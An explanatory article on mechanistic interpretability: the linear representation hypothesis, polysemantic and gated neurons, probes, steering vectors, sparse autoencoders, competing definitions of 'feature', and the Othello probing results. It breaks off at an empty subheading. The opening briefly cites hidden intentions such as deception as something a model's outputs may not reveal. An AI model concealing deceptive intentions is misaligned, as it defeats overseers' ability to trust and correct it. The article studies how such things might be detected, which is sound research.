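# The linear representation hypothesis and polysemantic neurons: what formal definitions of features require

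## Neurons, activation vectors and directions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. Much of the field rests on two claims about the numbers inside a network. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is a family of claims that concepts correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. The second is that many single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to, or contributes, several unrelated concepts. Both matter in practice because researchers who look for something inside a model have to decide which quantities to measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists hidden intentions, such as deception, among the things they may have to look for there because the model's outputs do not show them.

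### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and first gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then changes these vectors, and a final matrix turns each one into a score for every token that might come next.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this process in a way that most later work has adopted. No layer overwrites the vector. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. The running sum is the residual stream. For one transformer layer, with its two parts:

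stream after attention = stream before + attention output

stream after the layer = stream after attention + feed-forward output

Attention carries information between positions in the text. In "she moored at the bank", it can carry information about mooring to the position of "bank". The feed-forward layer, or MLP, contains the neurons and works on each position separately. According to Elhage and colleagues, the residual stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and tens of thousands wide in large ones. A single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers.

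An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input. We can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Both the residual stream and the neurons of a feed-forward layer give activation vectors, but their coordinates differ in status because of how neurons work.

### One gated neuron

In the older design, a neuron takes the dot product of its input with a weight vector, which means it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the products. The result is large when the vectors point in similar directions. A function called ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The resulting number scales an output vector, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

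Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested neurons with a second dot product that acts as a gate. One variant, SwiGLU, is now common; Llama 3 uses it, for example. Write x for the residual stream vector at one position, after a rescaling step called normalization. A SwiGLU neuron has three weight vectors, each as long as x: a gate vector g, an input vector u and an output vector w. Leaving out constant terms, its activation a is

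a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and the neuron adds a × w to the residual stream. The function in the gate is SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), also known as Swish. For large positive z it nearly equals z. For large negative z it is close to zero, and in between it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28 at the lowest. The whole layer is thousands of such neurons side by side, and its output is the sum of what they add.

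A third weight vector adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. The gated model still predicted missing text better, with a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.636, compared with 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer did not explain the improvement.

The important consequence for interpretability is that a SwiGLU neuron's activation can be positive or negative, whereas a ReLU neuron's is never negative. The gate score g · x determines whether the SwiGLU neuron is active, and u · x can then make the activation positive or negative. Suppose the gate score is 4, so that SiLU gives about 3.93. If u · x is 3, the activation is about 11.8 and the neuron adds 11.8w. If u · x is −3, the neuron subtracts 11.8w. The neuron's positive and negative activations are called its two poles, and they can occur on quite different inputs.

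*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives an idealized example of a neuron whose gate vector matches "the next token should be a verb" and whose input and output vectors both match the word "review". When a verb is due, the neuron strengthens "review" if the residual stream already points towards it, and weakens "review" further if the stream points away from it. The dip in SiLU has a smaller effect. At a gate score of −1 the function gives about −0.27, so a weakly closed gate lets through a small activation with its sign reversed. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which this effect could not be ignored.

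Which pole counts as positive is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both u and w leaves the neuron's effect unchanged. A researcher who looks only at positive activations may therefore miss what a neuron mostly does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) show such a case in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the gate of neuron 2760 in layer 28 is open only when the neuron's activation is negative. The neuron therefore adds −w, which promotes the token "John". It does so both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks like a mixture when judged by the inputs that activate it, even though what it adds has a single function.

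### Neuron axes and other directions

The activations of a feed-forward layer with n neurons form a vector h = (h1, h2, …, hn) in a space where each neuron is one axis. A vector v of length one defines a direction in this space, which may involve many neurons. The dot product v · h measures how far h extends along that direction. A neuron is the special case in which v has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. The space has n axes but, when n is at least two, infinitely many directions.

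The architecture does not make the axes of the residual stream more important than other directions. Suppose we apply a rotation Q to the stream vector x and to the vectors g, u and w of every neuron. Rotations preserve dot products, so (Qg) · (Qx) = g · x, and likewise for u. Each neuron therefore has the same activation a as before, and it now adds a × Qw to the stream, which is its old contribution rotated. If we also rotate the other weights that read from or write to the stream, the final scores stay the same, although the stream's coordinates change.

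Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this for transformers whose normalization step only divides a vector by its length, and showed how to convert models with the other common kind of normalization into that form. They then rotated the stream so that its least-used directions lined up with coordinates, and deleted those coordinates. The rotation doesn't reduce accuracy, so any loss comes from the deletion. This method removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B, and the smaller model kept 99% of the original's performance on tasks it had no extra training for.

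The same trick fails on the neurons, because ReLU and SiLU act on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A rotation here would therefore change what the network computes. The multiplication in a gated layer also acts on each coordinate separately, since each neuron's gate applies only to that neuron's own input score. Renumbering the neurons, or doubling u and halving w, has no effect on the output, but blending two neurons into two new ones generally changes it.

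In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for such axes. They say that a privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether a neuron has a meaning. But they warn that, although it makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons, it does not guarantee that they will.

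Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a trained model with 200 million parameters and a stream 1,280 numbers wide. They found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values, whereas large values should spread over many coordinates if the stream's axes were arbitrary. When they randomly rotated a trained model, including its weights, its prediction error barely changed, which means that the computation did not depend on the special coordinates. They mainly suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately and so treats the axes in which the weights are stored differently from other directions. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation with a small language model that showed no such coordinates when trained with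 plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

### Probes, steering vectors, interventions and sparse autoencoders

Four tools come up again and again in the evidence about directions and neurons.

A probe is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a labelled property of the input from activation vectors. A linear probe learns a direction v and a threshold, and predicts that the property is present when v · h exceeds the threshold, where h is the activation vector. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it.

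A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. They often obtain one by averaging the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. A neuron's output vector can also be used as a steering vector, which is why Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector".

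Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* shows that a single vector can change how a model describes itself. It covers all 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 12,288 neurons in each of 36 layers. The model answered "Who are you?" once with each neuron's output vector added to the residual stream and once with it subtracted. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI, as in "I am a smallpox virus." That count relies on labels from another language model, which no person has checked.

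In an intervention, a researcher sets part of a network's activations to a chosen value and observes the effect on later computation. In an interchange intervention, the chosen value comes from a run of the same network on a different input. Because the researcher changes the activations but not the input, a change in the output is evidence that those activations play a causal role, and a probe cannot provide such evidence.

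A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned list. The list usually contains many more directions than the vector has entries. The training needs no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each direction stands for.

Except for interventions, these tools usually need training data: probes and steering vectors need labelled examples, and sparse autoencoders need a large sample of activations. Neurons are already part of the model, so finding them takes no training data. If neurons turned out to be readable, researchers could avoid much of this work.

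### Two concepts in two neurons

A very small network is enough to keep directions and neurons apart. It has two neurons and stores two yes/no concepts, A and B, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. Its activation vector is

h = A(1, 1) + B(1, −1)

so neuron 1 holds h1 = A + B and neuron 2 holds h2 = A − B. There are only four cases.

| A | B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | (h1 + h2)/2 | (h1 − h2)/2 |
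|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons respond to both concepts. When neuron 1 has the value 1, the concept present could be A or B, and when neuron 2 has the value 0, either both concepts are present or neither is. Together, though, the two activations determine both concepts. Adding them cancels B and leaves 2A, and subtracting the second from the first cancels A and leaves 2B, so A = (h1 + h2)/2 and B = (h1 − h2)/2 in every row. A linear probe could learn either formula. Each concept has its own direction, and the two directions are at right angles, so the presence of one concept does not affect the reading of the other.

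Splitting the neurons into positive and negative poles helps only with neuron 2. It is positive only for A without B and negative only for B without A, so each pole has a single, if slightly odd, meaning. Neuron 1 is never negative, and its positive pole still responds to either concept.

The network has two neurons for two concepts, so mixed neurons do not prove superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The mixing here comes entirely from the angle between the concept directions and the neuron axes. If h were a residual stream, rotating it by 45 degrees would put A on one coordinate and B on the other, which would show that the mixing depended only on the choice of coordinates. That rotation is not available for neurons with a nonlinearity.

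The formula for this network makes its concepts directions and its neurons mixtures. Nobody has such a formula for a trained language model, so whether its concepts are directions and whether its neurons are mixtures are both open questions, and researchers disagree about them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues thought in 2022 that neurons in large language models rarely match clean concepts. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neuron poles have one main function. A month later, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) supported that view with experiments but allowed that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

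## What counts as a feature

Whether the Llama neuron for "John" has one feature or several depends on what counts as a feature. Researchers use the word in at least five ways.

| A feature is … | Circular? | Depends on human concepts? | Could a network lack such features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a property of the input that people can name | No | Yes | Yes, if it uses only properties without names |
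| a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron | Slightly | Not in principle | Yes, if neurons stay mixed at every size |
| a primitive of the algorithm that the network implements | No, but it assumes that there is one such algorithm | No | Yes, if there is no clean algorithm |
| a direction that a sparse autoencoder finds | No | Only when someone labels the direction | No, because the training always produces a list |
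| a function that assigns a label to each input | No | Only if people choose the labels | The function exists anyway, but the network may not represent it |

### Properties that people can name

*Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, considers defining features as human-understandable concepts present in the input. Most published examples fit this definition, but the paper raises a problem with it. If AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, relied on an important chemical structure that no chemist yet understood, that structure would not count as a feature.

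Naming features also doesn't determine where one ends and the next begins. Smith (2024) asks in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is any simpler. Smith also describes a counter in a program that repeats a step. The counter has a definite role in the computation, but it matches nothing in the program's input or output. Someone who looked only at the inputs that change it would have trouble naming it.

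### Neurons in a sufficiently large network

For most of their paper, Elhage and colleagues take a feature to be a property of the input that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. The property doesn't need to have a name. Curve detectors qualify because they consistently appear in capable vision models. If researchers have so far seen a property only in polysemantic neurons, the hope is that a larger model would give it its own neuron.

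Defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron is slightly circular, as its proponents conceded. To check whether a neuron in the larger network is dedicated to one property, a researcher must already be able to tell one property from a mixture, which is the distinction the definition was meant to provide. Under this definition, calling a neuron polysemantic also becomes a prediction about a larger network that may not exist. The required size is unspecified, so the list of features could depend on the size chosen. For example, a network might have one neuron for dogs at one size and a neuron for each breed at another.

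### Primitives of the network's algorithm

Interpretability researchers tend to define features as the computational primitives of the algorithm that a network implements. They are thinking of decompiling software, where an engineer recovers a program's variables from machine code. Lawrence Chan, who has worked on some of the best-understood small networks, objects that there may be no unique clean algorithm to recover. Even if there is one, researchers may be unable to find or understand it.

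Chan's example is a small transformer trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, as when adding hours on a clock. The network represents each number by sines and cosines. To add a and b it can use the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

where w sets the frequency. The right-hand side contains products, and researchers have explained in three different ways how the feed-forward layer deals with them.

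Chan and colleagues first checked every possible input and concluded that the layer multiplies the sines and cosines, without explaining how. After studying other toy networks, Chan suggested that the layer builds each product out of squares, using straight-line pieces to approximate the two terms in

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

Chan and colleagues later found that the layer actually approximates a trigonometric integral whose value is the right answer. The primitives are products in the first account, squares in the second, and pieces of an approximate integral in the third.

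These three answers are not equally good, since the integral replaced the squares as the account of how the layer works. But the squares looked plausible for a time, even though the network was small enough for researchers to test every input, which nobody can do for a language model. As far as Chan knows, researchers can definitively call features primitives only in toy models trained on algorithmic tasks.

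Suppose a network sorts pictures into red eggs, red cubes, blue eggs and blue cubes. We could describe it with two variables, color and shape, or with four directions, one for each kind of object. If there were only twenty pictures, we could list what the network does with each. Chan thinks all three descriptions can be useful, just as it is useful for software testers to divide inputs into classes and test each one, and doesn't conclude that researchers should use "feature" only for primitives. But a description by cases may predict the wrong behavior on new inputs if the network computes with color and shape.

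### Whatever a sparse autoencoder finds

In much practical work, researchers avoid the question by training a sparse autoencoder and calling the directions it learns "features." This makes the claim that sparse autoencoders find a model's features true by definition.

Smith imagines a model that represents three colors and three shapes separately, using six directions, so each colored shape activates two. An autoencoder with enough capacity can instead learn nine directions, one for each combination, so that each input activates only one. Because its training rewards using few directions at a time, it may learn these nine even though the model uses six. *Methodological disaster zone* notes more generally that even with perfect reconstruction and a fixed level of sparsity, the learned features are not uniquely determined.

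Experiments on language models support the same conclusion. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann, et al., 2025) tested whether these autoencoders recover a unique and complete list of indivisible features. Moving directions from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one showed that the lists were incomplete. A second autoencoder, applied to the directions found by the first, broke some of them into parts.

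When researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, the resulting directions received automatic interpretability scores close to those for a trained model. A good score therefore doesn't show that a direction reflects anything the model has learned. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* proposes a stricter test, in which a researcher must distinguish five SAE directions from five made-up ones with similar properties. The researcher can't use the dataset but can, for example, inspect the model's weights. Success would be evidence that the features belong to the model and not only to the data.

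### Labels on inputs and the Othello case

The last definition is the easiest to state exactly. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, specify a feature f by a function y_f that gives every input x a label, together with a measure of error and a tolerance ε. Let h(x) be the activation vector at a chosen place in a chosen model. The model represents f linearly there if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

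average error between W h(x) + b and y_f(x) ≤ ε

over a chosen set of inputs. If the error is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this says that a linear probe mislabels at most a fraction ε of the inputs. To show that the model also uses the feature, Lee and colleagues require an intervention.

The definition isn't circular, but it excludes almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature but thought this too permissive, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not. The definition also distinguishes between concepts that share a name. As Lee and colleagues point out, some researchers study gender through word pairs such as "king" and "queen", and others through gender bias in sentences about a nurse. These are two different labelling functions, so a result about one need not hold for the other.

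Research on the board game Othello shows how much a probe's results can depend on the labels it is trained to predict. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They never showed it a board or told it the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of tiles at every layer, not much better than probes on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation did not have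 a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained model and changed the labels. Their probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). Black is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones. They report these accuracies, including somewhat lower ones than Li and colleagues for linear probes on color:

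| Probe | Labels | Accuracy, lowest to highest layer result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% to 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 63.4% to 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% to 99.6% |

The activations were the same in all three rows. With a tolerance of 2%, "mine" is linearly represented in the later layers, but "black" is not linearly represented in any.

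A linear probe can fail to recover a disc's colour even when the activations encode the two variables that determine it along separate directions. Let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 on odd moves and −1 on even ones. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. Suppose the activations contain m and t along separate directions. A linear probe can then compute only a score of the form pm + qt + r. This score should be positive for black and negative for white. The scores for the two black cases, p + q + r and −p − q + r, add up to 2r, so r must be positive. The scores for the two white cases, p − q + r and −p + q + r, also add up to 2r, so r must be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions, but a non-linear probe can recover the colour by combining m and t.

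This would also explain why the linear probes for color reached only about 75% accuracy. Averaged over a game, about half the tiles are empty, and "empty" means the same under both sets of labels. A probe that identified every empty tile but did no better than chance on the color of the others would be right about 75% of the time.

To test whether the model used the information their probes found, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10. Li and colleagues' more complicated edits, made with non-linear probes, had left an average of 0.12. These interventions confirm that the model uses the board, but they give little reason to choose between the labels "black" and "white" and the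 labels "mine" and "yours", because on any given move, turning a black disc white is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours" or the reverse.

Other evidence also supports the labels "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues found attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) that attend only to one player's moves, switching between odd and even positions at each step. The labels also fit the rules of the game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) notes that finding a legal move requires knowing only which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. Its linear probes for these labels reached 90.8% to 99.5% accuracy and worked even on a single-layer model.

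Nanda and colleagues took the case as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a model. They also imagine a model that computes gravitational force and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. Elhage and colleagues had already written in 2022 that linearity "depends on what you consider to be the features". A failed linear probe is therefore evidence about the labels tried, and other labels may succeed on the same activations.

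### Linear features and interpretable features

Smith's essay separates two assumptions that research on sparse autoencoders often runs together. To keep them apart, Smith calls a direction in activation space an "atom" and reserves "feature" for what the atom stands for. The argument that a list of features can fully describe a model then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. All, or the vast majority, of the features that a network uses are represented by atoms. This is the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis; the weak form says only that some or many are.
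2. Each atom has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Smith calls this the monosemanticity assumption.
3. Therefore, a large enough catalog of atoms and their meanings is a complete description of the network's computation.

Neither premise implies the other. A network could compute entirely with atoms, some of which, like the loop counter, made sense only to someone who understood the whole procedure. The catalog would then contain entries that nobody could read. A network could also have understandable features in a format more complicated than directions, and the catalog would leave those out. The weak hypothesis doesn't help, because we learn little about the rest of the features by finding many linear ones. Enumerative safety, a proposal to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous, requires both premises in full, but a search for one example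 of worrying behavior does not.

Smith doubts both the monosemanticity assumption and the strong linear hypothesis. On the first, Smith argues that an atom's meaning is its use in the network and may vary with context. In small language models, Smith found atoms that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, but the inputs that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested a more specific meaning. On the second, Smith borrows the idea of tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program may choose one move over another because a search 200 moves deep favored it, and no part of the program has to contain that reason. Likewise, a network could move knights correctly through a collection of heuristics, with no atom that represents the rule for how they move.

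One commenter replied that the difference between the premises may be only conceptual, because existing techniques can't yet tell whether an uninterpretable part of a network has nonlinear features or linear ones that humans can't understand. Smith agreed that experiments to distinguish these cases are hard to design and thought they should be a higher priority. The first commenter had also found, in a large evaluation of steering vectors, that steering worked poorly for many concepts, and took this as weak evidence against the strong hypothesis. Another commenter defended treating features as directions, arguing that when a layer has to both combine features and make decisions about them, each decision boundary has a direction perpendicular to it. Smith answered that the question was ultimately empirical.

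In further replies, Smith said that a structure would count against the strong hypothesis if it clearly served some function in the algorithm but didn't decompose into atoms. Someone asked whether a transformer's feed-forward layers were already an example. Smith called that the most straightforward interpretation, but noted that *Toy Models of Superposition* offers another, in which these layers approximately manipulate linear features and everything else acts as noise. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". Smith now thinks the version that includes monosemanticity probably always failed because it leads to an infinite regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must explain how the feature understands the concept. Smith finds the claim about atoms alone more defensible, though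 still doubtful, and warns that its supporters could protect it from any counterexample by defining "feature" more vaguely.

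## The different claims called the linear representation hypothesis

Smith doubts that directions represent nearly all of a network's features. To test whether they do, researchers first have to define what it means for a direction to represent one feature. They give at least four definitions and use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" for all of them. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers using the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The earliest, from 1976, was about people picturing numbers along an imaginary line.

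### Four claims

The oldest of the four claims in machine learning comes from word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In 2013, researchers noticed that the vector from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman". In the table, h is an activation vector and c is a constant.

| Claim | In symbols | What the vector is |
|---|---|---|
| Constant displacement | h(b) − h(a) ≈ v for all pairs of inputs a and b that differ only in the feature | a step from one activation vector to another |
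| Readability | p · h + c is positive when the feature is present and negative when it is absent | the weights p of a linear probe |
| Control | replacing h with h + αv changes the output as if the feature had changed | a steering vector v, with strength α |
| Weighted sum | h = c + x1v1 + x2v2 + …, where x1, x2, … are the strengths of the features | one vector for each feature |

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished the claims about displacement, readability and control. Their version of control requires the added vector to leave other concepts unchanged. For example, a vector that turns English output into French must not also turn a text about a man into one about a woman. In a talk on this work, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, the speaker said that the three notions "a priori do not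 obviously have anything to do with each other". Park and colleagues proved links between them for a model's last layer, using a specially chosen way of measuring angles.

Elhage and colleagues used the weighted sum to define a linear representation in 2022. Chris Olah, a co-author, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition was confusing and had combined two ideas: that each feature has a single dimension, and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Linearity in this sense requires that two features' vectors add when the features occur together, and that a feature's vector gets longer without changing direction when the feature becomes more intense. Olah thinks these requirements matter much more than the number of dimensions. If some features needed several dimensions, most interpretability methods would need little change, but if vectors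 didn't add and scale, researchers would have to rethink even how to interpret weights.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the weighted-sum claim from readability. A feature then has two vectors, one that the network adds when the feature is present and one that a probe uses to read it. To put numbers on the paper's example of the features "cat" and "happy", suppose the network adds (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy". The probe (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly, because its dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and its dot product with (1, 1) is 0. Similarly, the probe (0, 1) reads "happy" and is unaffected by "cat".

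To steer towards cats, we should add (1, 0), which raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happy reading unchanged. Adding the cat probe (1, −1) instead would raise the cat reading by 2 but also lower the happy reading by 1, so a perfect probe can be a poor steering vector.

A weighted sum also doesn't guarantee that linear probes will work. Suppose one number stores three features by taking the value 1, 2 or 3, and at most one feature is present at a time. The number identifies the feature, but no threshold separates 2 from both 1 and 3, so no linear probe can detect the middle feature. Conversely, a linear probe that works for one feature doesn't show that the whole activation vector is a weighted sum of features, because the network could build the rest of the vector another way.

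### Some features or all of them

Researchers can make any of these claims about some features or about all of them. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, the strong form allows exceptions, but Lee and colleagues restate it without any. A single counterexample refutes a claim about all features, and Lee and colleagues list several, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. To refute a claim about the vast majority of features, someone would have to estimate what share of a model's features are linear. Nobody has a complete list of features to count from, and each definition of a feature would produce a different list.

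The weak form of the hypothesis says that some features are linear. One clear example is enough to establish it, but no number of nonlinear features can refute it, because it doesn't claim that all features are linear. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* rightly calls the weak form well supported. But Lee and colleagues point out that models keep changing, so a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

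Researchers still rely on the weak form to justify their tools. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes linear representation as the basis for steering vectors, and defines the weak form as the claim that some features are "approximately" encoded as directions. Without a limit on the error, "approximately" makes the claim even harder to refute. Steering a particular feature also requires that feature to have a suitable direction, which the weak form does not guarantee.

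The linear subspace hypothesis says that all the information in a language model's activations about a given concept, such as verbal number (whether a verb is singular or plural), lies in one linear subspace. This claim is narrower than the strong form but easier to test, because we can erase the subspace and check whether any information about the concept remains. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) reports that linear erasure removed most of the information about verbal number, which is close to what the hypothesis predicts but doesn't fully confirm it.

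### One feature in one model

Lee and colleagues propose replacing "some" and "all" with claims about one feature at a time. Their definition requires each claim to name the model, the location inside it, the feature, the data and the error tolerance ε, and to say which of two things it asserts:

- **Formation.** A linear probe at that location can predict the feature's labels to within ε.
- **Use.** A specified intervention on the activations there changes the output in the way that a change in the feature should.

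Changing any one of these items can change the answer. In the Othello model, the test succeeded only when the labels were changed from "black" to "mine". The data matter too. Lee and colleagues cite a result in which GloVe word embeddings solved 75% of one collection of analogies like the one about kings and queens, but under 30% of a larger one. Location also matters, since probes and steering vectors for sentiment work best in a model's middle layers.

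The definition doesn't fix ε, so anyone who chooses it after seeing the probe's accuracy can pick a value that makes the formation claim true. It also sets no tolerance for the use claim, so it doesn't specify how often the output has to change. This matters because, in experiments, interventions often work on some inputs and fail on others.

### Why an accurate probe does not show use

A probe tests how the activations depend on the input. It doesn't test whether the model uses a feature, which depends on how the activations affect the output. Suppose one neuron is active for French text and another for formal text, and all of the second neuron's outgoing weights are zero. A probe can detect formality perfectly, but changing that neuron has no effect on the output.

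The probe may also detect something other than the concept it is labeled with. Park and colleagues point out that if French texts in the data were mostly about men, a probe for French could learn to rely partly on gender. Lee and colleagues cite a concern from earlier research that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of finding structure already there.

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, measured formation and use side by side. They studied facts such as "Paris is part of France" in four language models, keeping only facts that the model got right in a multiple-choice test. For each parent concept, such as France, they computed a vector. To test reading, they checked whether the vector with the largest dot product with the activation for "Paris" was the one for France. To test control, they subtracted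 the France vector, added the Germany vector, and counted a success if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". These are their results for organisms, where a typical fact is that dolphins are cetaceans:

| Model | Correct parent read from activations | Successful steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 |
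| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The last three models are about equally easy to read, but steering works more than four times as often in Llama 3.1 8B as in Qwen3 14B. Two controls support these results. When Sakata and colleagues shuffled the parent labels in the test, accuracy fell below 0.02 in every model. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B with random vectors of the same length, the average success rate across all five subject areas was 0.0014, compared with 0.56 for the real vectors.

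The low score for Qwen3 14B shows that these particular vectors give little control over its answers. It doesn't show that the model fails to use information about organisms, since the model had answered those questions correctly and may use the information in another form.

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) treats formation and use as separate questions. It studies the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on sound rather than spelling, as in "a university" and "an hour". It first looks for a direction that encodes the sound, then tests whether the information is concentrated in that direction and whether the model uses it to predict the article.

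### Changes of coordinates

Even a claim that names the model, location, feature and data can depend on the units in which we happen to write the activations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that each linear claim must therefore state which changes of coordinates leave it unchanged. (A group, in mathematics, is a set of changes that we can combine and undo.)

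If we stretch the first axis of a two-dimensional space by a factor of 2, every activation (h1, h2) becomes (2h1, h2). A displacement v = (1, 1) between two activations stretches with them and becomes (2, 1). A probe p = (1, 1) must become (1/2, 1) to give every input the same score as before, because the first coordinate is now twice as large.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement v | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
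| Probe p | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Readout p · v | 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 | 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2 |
| Cosine between p and v | 1 | 0.8 |

The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. After the stretch, the lengths are √5 and √1.25, whose product is 2.5, so the cosine is 2/2.5 = 0.8. Moving along v raises the probe's score by 2 in both descriptions, but the probe and the displacement point the same way only in the first.

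If an invertible matrix A changes every activation h into Ah, a displacement v becomes Av and a probe p becomes A⁻ᵀp. A computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length, so the difference is easy to overlook. Researchers often compare probes with steering vectors by their cosine, or add a probe's weights to the activations as a steering vector. Yao and colleagues accept the cosine comparison if the only permitted changes preserve angles. Adding the weights also requires the changes to preserve lengths.

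They sort common claims by the changes that the claims survive:

| Permitted changes | What stays the same | A claim that survives |
|---|---|---|
| any reversible linear map, plus a shift | parallel steps, probe readouts, the dimension of a subspace | "the step from singular to plural is constant" |
| rotations, reflections, equal scaling of all axes, and shifts | also the angles between directions | "these two feature directions are at right angles" |
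| rotations, reflections and shifts | also lengths and distances | "a steering vector of length 5 is enough" |

A full statement of a claim, on this account, also names the mathematical object, the procedure that produced it and the property it is supposed to have. The procedure matters because, when the coordinates change, only some procedures give a result that changes in the same way as the activations. If we stretch the activations, the difference between two averages stretches in the same way. But principal component analysis finds the direction in which the data vary most, and stretching the first axis far enough makes that axis the main direction, whatever the main direction was before.

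#### Changes that the architecture permits

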